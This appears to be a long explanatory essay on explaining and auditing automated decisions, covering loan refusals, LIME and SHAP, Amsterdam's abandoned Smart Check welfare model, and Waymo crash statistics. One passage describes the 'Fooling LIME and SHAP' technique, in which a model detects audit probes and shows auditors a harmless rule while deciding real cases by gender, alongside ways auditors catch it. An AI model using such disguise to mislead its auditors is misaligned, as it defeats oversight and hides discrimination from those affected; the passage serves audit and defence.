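To find the smallest change that would get an application approved, the lender has to decide how many euros of debt are equivalent to a year at the same address. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who in 2017 proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to meet the aims of the GDPR, suggest measuring each change against how much that fact usually varies from person to person. A computer then searches for the passing application closest to the real one. The search requires only running the model many times, so it also works for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

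An attribution needs a point of comparison, because a fact can only raise or lower a score relative to something. The table compares Marta with the average applicant (who scores 79) and the average person who only just passed (53).

| Fact | Marta | Average applicant | Effect on Marta's score | Just passed | Effect on Marta's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,600 | −4 | €2,100 | +6 |
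| Debts | €6,000 | €5,000 | −3 | €7,000 | +3 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −18 | 0.5 | −18 |
| Years at address | 1 | 9 | −16 | 4 | −6 |
| Total | | | −41 | | −15 |

In both comparisons, missed payments are the main reason for the refusal and her recent move is the second. Her debts count slightly against her in one and slightly in her favour in the other, though neither comparison contains an error. The commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose their reasons by either comparison, and here both would put the same two reasons at the top of the notice.

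That notice would not tell Marta that repaying €4,000 would have got her the loan. Debt explains little of her low score, but it may be the easiest of the four facts to change. The counterfactual gives her a target, although the lender could change its formula before she applies again. The attribution is more useful if she wants to dispute the decision. If one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else, she knows the mistake is worth correcting. She can also object that counting years at an address penalises recent immigrants. She would not have known the lender used that factor if it had mentioned only her debts.

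### Reasons that are not the real ones

Marta's explanations are exact because the formula is a simple sum. Anyone who could see the formula could work them out, which is one attraction of readable models. For a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, lenders often use general-purpose methods to estimate how much each fact contributed to the result. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, make many altered copies of an application and measure how the model's output changes. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the results for copies close to the original. SHAP replaces some of the applicant's facts with other people's and averages the effect of each fact over many combinations.

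Such an explanation can be unfaithful even if everyone involved is honest. A simple sum may fit the model badly. Some altered copies describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the model's output for them means little. When two facts tend to go together, as income and rent do, one method may attribute the result to income and another to rent. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Most had seen explanation methods give conflicting results in their work, and they had no principled way to choose between them.

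Dishonest lenders have more options. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to discriminate and still show an auditor innocent explanations. They exploit the fact that the altered copies tend to look unlike real applications:

1. The company trains a program to tell real applications from altered copies.
2. It decides real applications by a forbidden factor, such as gender.
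3. It sends the altered copies to a harmless rule, for instance one that looks at the size of the repayments relative to income.

The explanation method then mostly describes the harmless rule, which never decides a real case. The researchers tried this on a standard set of 1,000 German loan applications, among other data. LIME identified gender as the main factor in the openly discriminatory model, but largely missed it once they added the disguise. The disguise also worked on SHAP, though less well.

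An auditor who can run the model has several ways to catch this:

- Change the factor that the explanation names and run the application again. If the score hardly moves, the explanation is wrong.
- Take real applications, change only the applicant's gender and compare the decisions. The altered applications still look real, so the disguise should fail.
- Compare approval rates and later repayments across groups. This can reveal a factor that stands in for a forbidden one, as a postcode can for race, which the gender swap would miss.

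Counterfactuals are easier to check, since running the model once would show whether smaller debts would have reversed the decision to refuse Marta. But a true counterfactual can still conceal the role of her address, because the lender could always choose, from the four changes open to her, one that doesn't mention it.

Applicants cannot run any of these tests without somebody who has access to the model, so the CJEU's rule about handing secrets to an authority matters as much as the right to an explanation. In CK's case, the explanation was plainly inconsistent with the refusal, so nobody needed sophisticated methods to suspect a problem.

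### Self-advocacy and the check on outcomes

Kate Vredenburgh gives a philosophical defence of such rights in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. People need to know the rules in order to plan, as Marta does if she wants a loan next year. People who have suffered an error or an injustice also need to know what happened so that they can hold someone to account. An institution that hides its reasons takes both abilities away, even if its decisions are mostly right. The CJEU reasoned in a similar way when it tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest an automated decision.

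Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) appeared earlier but suggests a reply. Krishnan argues that people usually want to understand an algorithm in order to check that it is justified or free of discrimination, and that they can often check this in other ways. To find out whether a lender discriminates, investigators can examine the data that went into its model and the decisions that came out. Looking inside the model may even mislead them, because a model with no variable for race can still treat racial groups very differently.

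The dispute over the Apple Card supports both of them. In 2019 a software developer complained that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. As Krishnan would predict, it reached this conclusion by comparing how similar applicants had fared. But the regulator also criticised the bank's customer service and said that a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust. Customers had been unable to find out the reasons for their credit limits, and a statistical study two years later did not help anyone who wanted to correct a record or plan an application.

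Checks on outcomes also need data and a law that can be enforced. Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask about race or sex except for mortgages, so analysts often have to guess them from names and addresses. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that, under a rule issued in April 2026 and in effect since 21 July, the CFPB no longer regards the Act as covering disparate impact, or harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that such claims survive under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued in October to overturn the rule. For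 now, even if an investigator showed that a lender's model disadvantages black applicants for credit cards, the CFPB might not consider this a violation.

Krishnan's argument is convincing about discrimination between groups, and it would be a mistake to rely on individual explanations to detect it. Marta cannot tell from her own notice how the lender treats anyone else. Vredenburgh's argument is stronger about individual errors, because a model can treat every group alike and still refuse one person on the strength of somebody else's missed payment. What her argument supports, though, is an explanation of the decision. Marta needs to know which facts counted, roughly how much, and what would change the result. A lender can supply all of this for a model whose inner workings nobody understands, provided that someone has tested whether the answers are true. (When the state makes the decision,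 its power over citizens may call for more.)

### What lenders do

Many lenders still meet these duties with scorecards much like the one used to refuse Marta, partly because they can read the reasons directly from them. Others use complex models and produce the reasons separately, although some writers conclude from the duties that opaque models have no place in lending. The credit bureau Equifax began marketing a neural network for credit scoring in 2018. It constrains the network so that, for example, another missed payment can never improve a score, which allows it to generate reasons that make sense to applicants. The online lending company Upstart uses machine learning on a wide range of data, including education and employment, and sends the same legally required notices as other lenders.

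Upstart also provides some evidence of the benefit. The CFPB reported in 2019 that the company's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, with average interest rates 16% lower on approved loans. Upstart ran the comparison itself. Its model differed from the traditional one in both its data and its complexity, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain required an opaque model.

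In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The survey covered all uses of AI in finance, not just lending, but it shows that firms in a heavily regulated industry use AI before they fully understand it.

The duties have probably kept lenders from using some models, though there is no record of those they considered and rejected. The duties also affect the design of the models lenders adopt, as Equifax's constraints show. The more serious worry is that lenders can meet the duty with false reasons. In 2022, the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested explanation software from seven companies on credit models. Some of the programs reliably identified facts that influenced the predictions, even in complex models, but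 none was best on every test. A lender that chooses its software carefully can therefore give reasons that are reasonably likely to be faithful to the model, but the applicant cannot tell whether the lender chose carefully.

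## Welfare checks in Amsterdam: an explainable model that was abandoned

People who are refused welfare can't turn to another government the way people who are refused a loan can try another lender. Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose a model that people could read, published how it worked and tested it for bias. It stopped using the model after a pilot of a few months because it could not show that the model was fair.

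### Scores without reasons

Amsterdam wanted to avoid a repeat of the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. From 2013 the national tax office used a model trained on past cases to predict which childcare-benefit claims were likely to be wrong. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand, but the system gave them no reasons for the scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise a claim's score. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud at nearly 35,000, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many had to pay back tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

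An official who saw that nationality had raised a score might have objected. But explaining the score would not have changed the rule that did much of the damage, which let officials demand back a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake.

A second national system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), ended in court. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that public bodies supplied data about residents to an agency, which replaced the names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. The agency then restored the identities of people who looked suspicious and sent their data to the social affairs ministry for further examination. The government gave a few examples of warning signs, such as a bank balance that rose sharply within a year. It kept the risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's method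 of examination secret, even from parliament, because it feared that fraudsters would learn to avoid detection.

Six organisations sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. They objected to several features of the law:

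- It did not say which facts could justify the conclusion that someone was an increased risk.
- It did not require anyone to tell people that the system had processed their data or reported them as a risk.
- It allowed the use of 17 broad categories of data, which covered almost any kind of personal information.
- It did too little to guard against discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, and the system might have linked risk to low income or an immigrant background without anyone intending it.

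The court called the law "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", objecting to secrecy rather than complexity. The judges saw no sign that SyRI used deep learning, the method behind large neural networks, although the law would have allowed it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that the court said little about fraud detection in general. A city that published its method might still satisfy a court.

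### Fifteen facts and a threshold

Caseworkers in Amsterdam look through each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city was more interested in keeping people out of debt than in catching fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much must pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and to save €2.4 million a year.

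The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model from the same family as the one for pneumonia patients. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

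Smart Check turned an applicant's total points into a score between 0 and 1 and flagged the application if the score was above 0.56. In a standard model of this type, that means a total above about 0.24. Suppose an applicant named Eva has a total of 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from having several addresses on file. Her score is 0.60, so the model flags her. Without the address points, her total would be 0.1 and her score 0.52, below the threshold. A caseworker can see that the addresses made the difference and check whether one of them is out of date.

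### Four ways to measure fairness

The city first ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
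|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When these rates differ, no model that sometimes flags people wrongly can give both groups equal results on all four measures. For instance, if the model wrongly flagged a quarter of the blameless people in each group, the group with more blameless people would have more wrongly flagged members.

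The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

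The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. The following numbers are invented to illustrate a common version of this method. Suppose 20 of 50 past cases involving people with a Western nationality were worth investigating, as were 30 of 50 involving people with a non-Western nationality. If nationality made no difference, each group would have 25 cases worth investigating.

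| Past cases | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the result. The model therefore gains less from facts that are useful mainly because they reveal nationality.

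After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the two groups now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents, whom the original model had already treated worse than other applicants, were at an even greater disadvantage, which the city had not checked for.

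### Approval from experts, objections from recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare, did not. It heard a detailed presentation in late 2021 and asked the city to stop in March 2022. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's three objections:

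- The model used facts such as year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- The city would process everyone's personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and several other variables but continued with the project. The council had been able to make a specific objection because it could see which variables the model used, and that objection improved the model. The council remained unconvinced that the city should have such a model.

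Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, similarly warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect combinations of groups, such as migrant women, and that bias against them would be hard to detect. The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Council member Elisabeth IJmker thought the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide.

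### The bias returns in reverse

The pilot ran from April to August 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, about one in four. A staff member then went through a six-question checklist before deciding whether to pass a flagged application on. One question was whether the three facts that had most influenced the score clearly pointed to a problem. The application form told people about the model and allowed them to opt out, but nobody did.

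The model was now 22% more likely to flag women wrongly than men, and more likely to flag Dutch applicants wrongly than others. Caseworkers had treated these same groups worse before the project began. If about half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, chance alone could easily produce a 22% gap. The city could not determine from its own analysis whether the model discriminated.

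Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The city concluded that the model selected applications better than its staff had, and Çapkurt, vice-chair of the commission that approved the project, repeats this. The pilot could not settle the question because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no caseworker results from the same months to compare it with. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers, as the MASAI trial did with mammograms, would have given the city a much clearer answer.

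Part of the problem was that the threshold suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but it had no equally obvious way to fix the reversed bias.

The project team asked for about another year. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do that, and that the city should have asked how much bias is acceptable. The city council agreed to the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

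### Whether outcome figures would have been enough

The city found the reversed bias by counting wrong flags in each group, not by reading the model, and it could have done the same with a neural network. The model's inputs did not include gender or nationality, so none of its graphs could show how it treated women or Dutch nationals. Even with a readable model and the city's help, Lighthouse Reports found it difficult to say why performance had declined.

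Being able to read the model helped staff check individual flags, since they could see which facts had mattered most. There is no evidence on whether this improved their decisions. The Participation Council needed only a list of the model's inputs to object to its use of age, and a city can publish such a list for an opaque model too.

However, outcome figures are less reliable here than in breast screening. Laboratory tests can show whether a woman has cancer, but the city admitted that its staff judged subjectively whether an application deserved investigation. If investigators are too suspicious of one group, a model that copies their judgments will appear accurate.

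Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes this part of a general argument against predicting crime and welfare fraud. It argues that governments have no reliable record of who commits fraud, so they train models on substitutes such as honest mistakes in applications. It concludes that these systems will inevitably discriminate, even after developers remove sensitive information, because past injustice has shaped the records. Making the model readable would not answer this objection. Smart Check supports the point about poor records, but not the prediction that bias will always fall on the groups that have suffered most from it in the past. In the pilot, Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

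Outcome figures also cover only what someone decides to count. The city had not examined outcomes for parents, but outside journalists did, because the city gave them its code and documents as soon as they asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned only the totals. This arrangement required trust, and the city could not reproduce all its own earlier results, but it is a practical way for outsiders to examine a system without seeing personal records. In earlier investigations, the journalists had needed months or years to get such material. Rotterdam told them that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

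The investigation appeared in June 2025, long after the city had acted on its own figures. But the prospect of public criticism seems to have influenced the decision. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a badly biased algorithm, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

Figures of this kind are available only after the model has been used on people. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that one can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. Reading a model in advance might prevent some of it, as the asthma rule showed, but Amsterdam's developers had a readable model and did not foresee what happened. A short pilot at least limits how many people are harmed.

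### Power that citizens can examine

Suppose that Smart Check had passed every test, with fewer investigations and no measurable bias. The philosopher Seth Lazar would still want the city to explain it. His argument in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) has roughly four steps:

1. Officials who use a computer system to decide whom to investigate are exercising power over citizens.
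2. Good results are not enough to justify this power. Officials must also use it by fair procedures, and they must be the people with the authority to use it.
3. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether these conditions hold.
4. They cannot find out unless officials can explain how they make decisions, including how the computer systems they rely on work.

A ruler who decided every case well but in secret would fail this test. The duty Lazar describes differs from an individual's right to reasons, because officials owe the explanation to the whole community, including people who never apply for welfare. London's defence of opaque medical software rests on results, so it does not address this duty.

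The main reply is that the public is owed a justification, but that this does not have to include a model's inner workings. In *Transparency as design publicity* (2021), Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose that an organisation publish what its system is for, how success is measured and how well the system does. They argue that if the goals and results are justifiable and the organisation applies the system consistently, its decisions are justified even when some rest on wrong predictions. Stefan Buijsman argued similarly in 2024 that the public mainly needs to know how an organisation has interpreted values such as fairness, what it therefore required of the system, and whether the system meets those requirements. An organisation can also let people appeal if they believe it has made a mistake in their case.

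Smart Check supports this reply. The developers' most important choice was to equalise the share of people wrongly flagged across groups rather than, for instance, the share of flags that were wrong. A citizen can understand and dispute that choice without seeing the model's graphs, and would not find it by studying them.

However, besides a purpose and a success rate, the SyRI court wanted the law to show which facts could justifiably make someone a suspect. People may reasonably object if a city treats frequent moves as grounds for suspicion, even if this improves its predictions. A list of inputs partly meets the court's demand, and tests that change one fact at a time go further. With a readable model, the city can show how much each fact counts. This is a good reason for governments to prefer readable models where they work about as well as opaque ones, but it doesn't show that opaque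 models are never acceptable.

Published claims also need to be kept up to date. The city described Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register, in an entry called *Researchworthiness* that explains the model's purpose, data and human checks. The entry also says that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process does, a claim made before the pilot. The September 2025 version marks the model as out of use but keeps this claim and does not mention the pilot's results. A citizen who relied on it would think the model fairer than the evidence supports.

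Publication also does not settle who had the authority to start the project. The city overrode the advice of the Participation Council and told the elected council only when the work was nearly finished. An earlier vote would have done more to meet this part of Lazar's demand than further detail about the model. A government that hopes to gain acceptance by offering a right of appeal may also be disappointed. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it, though trust is not the same as legitimacy.

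Lazar's demand also applies to caseworkers, because they exercise the same power. When Amsterdam abandoned the model, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions, but by mid-2025 it had postponed it several times.

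## Driverless cars: safety statistics and liability without an explanation

A crash is easier to establish than welfare fraud. Amsterdam's figures depended on investigators' opinions about which applications deserved a closer look, but there is little room for opinion about whether an arm is broken or an airbag has opened. Statistics should therefore be good evidence about driverless cars, even for people who don't understand the software. But nobody has randomly assigned trips to human and computer drivers, as the Swedish trial did with mammograms, so the evidence depends on finding a fair comparison with human drivers.

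### Modules and single networks

The software in a driverless car turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering and braking. The older design divides this work among four modules:

1. Perception finds the objects around the car and labels them.
2. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.
3. Planning chooses a path.
4. Control turns the path into movements of the wheels and brakes.

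The perception and prediction modules usually rely on neural networks, and nobody can follow how such a network decides that a patch of pixels shows a cyclist. But each module passes on something a person can read, such as "cyclist, 14 metres ahead, moving left". After an accident, investigators can see which module went wrong, even if they cannot see why.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to work out that she was crossing. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a marked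 crossing. NBC Bay Area reports that the investigators also cited an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber and a safety driver distracted by her phone. Investigators could reconstruct the accident because the software's labels were readable, but nobody at Uber had used those labels to prevent it.

The opposite design is a single network that takes in camera images and puts out steering commands. Engineers at the chip company Nvidia showed in 2016 that such a network could learn to follow a road by imitating human drivers, without anyone labelling lane markings in the images. Tesla and the British company Wayve have since built far larger systems on the same principle. The designers don't have to decide in advance which facts about a scene matter. However, if the car fails to brake for a cyclist, there may be no label showing how the system classified the cyclist. Engineers can still replay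 the recording with one thing changed, such as a shadow, and see whether the system brakes.

Many systems lie between these extremes. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, says it trains its networks together but still has them produce lists of objects and road features that engineers can check.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in California, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day (cited in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record,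 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Remote staff can give a car information about an unusual scene, but the software does the driving.

Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same places. It includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

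| Crashes | Human baseline | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| With an airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| With any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury crashes involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
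| Injury crashes involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crashes involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The improvement is smallest for rear-end collisions, probably because the driver behind is usually human. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that in two-vehicle rear-end collisions, Waymo's cars ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could just about be chance.

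### Building the human baseline

Until June 2025, companies had to report even slight contacts to the federal government. The threshold is now closer to the one for police reports, but human drivers still leave many crashes unreported. Waymo therefore builds its baseline for injury crashes in four steps:

1. It takes police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles, and official estimates of the miles people drive, for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways.
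2. It counts the vehicles that crashed, not the crashes. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a rate based on crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
3. It adds the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The last step can change the result a lot. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre, so their average is 2.8. If Waymo does four-fifths of its driving in the centre, a fair comparison would set its rate against 5.2 instead.

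Teoh and colleagues used a simpler method. They read the reports on 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars.

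The two baselines differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported injuries explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably arises because Waymo's baseline gives extra weight to busy streets, while Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urban area. They found that Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with the 90% Waymo reports, but only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, though this was based on two crashes. The evidence that Waymo has fewer crashes is strong, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

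Critics also object to comparing the cars with the average driver, which Streetsblog USA (2026) considers too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below this average does not make a driverless car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Waymo does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with recent models driven by people. Injury claims were 90% lower than for those models and 92% lower than for all cars, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference.

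Empty cars also lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving, because they have nobody aboard to injure. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, and Teoh and colleagues found that the car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as injury crashes did.

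None of these results can be applied to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that operators must report their crashes but not their mileage, and that only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. Nearly all the crash reports also had passages blacked out. The companies are opaque as well as their models, but a reporting rule could fix the companies' opacity without any progress in interpretability.

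### School buses

Crash statistics can miss dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that Austin's school district counted 19 cases between the start of the school year and November 2025 in which a Waymo illegally passed a stopped bus. An expert who reviewed the cases told KQED that Waymo was not entirely at fault in every case.

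Waymo changed the software and filed a recall in December. The incidents continued, including one on 12 January 2026 that the NTSB is investigating. On 6 November 2026 the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator said most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo considered the new software fully installed. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites.

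This is some of the better evidence that people need to understand the model. A school district found the fault by watching the cars, without needing an explanation, but repairing it is harder. An engineer who finds a mistake in a readable rule can correct it and check which situations the correction covers. With a neural network, the engineer can only retrain the model or add a restriction from outside, then test it on as many buses as possible. Those tests may leave out the angle or lighting that causes the next failure.

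### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are the outcome that matters most and the hardest to measure, because they are rare. Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a death, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest death rate that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

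(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After *n* miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* deaths per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show that a driverless fleet is no worse, its operator would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. Driving that far would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

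Each death raises the requirement, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to the first figure, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Reyes Law, a law firm that reviewed the federal crash file, notes a later fatal crash in Tempe and stresses that such reports do not establish fault. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, came after the period Waymo's figures cover. A car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

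With two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is 6.3 / 271.3 million, or about 2.3 per 100 million miles. The national average is a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. The counts in Teoh and colleagues' study imply that on ordinary roads in Waymo's cities, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles are involved in a fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo's observed rate is a third of that, but its upper limit is slightly higher than the human rate, so the record does not yet prove that its cars are involved in fatal crashes less often. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report fatalities separately. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are more common.

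The formula also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. Waymo points out that the cities in its figures get no appreciable snow, and in September it opened its service to the public in Denver, which does. Millions of miles in Phoenix say little about an icy hill. (The formula assumes as well that a system behaves the same when nobody is testing it. That is reasonable for a car, but less so for language models that can recognise a test.)

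The other assumption is that the software stays the same, but Waymo's figures combine every version it has used. Strictly, the count of miles would have to restart with each new version. A fleet that covered four million miles a week would need about sixteen months to reach 275 million, and by then the company would have replaced the software several times. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool versions when they study safety technology, and that recent miles make up most of its total because the fleet has grown so fast.

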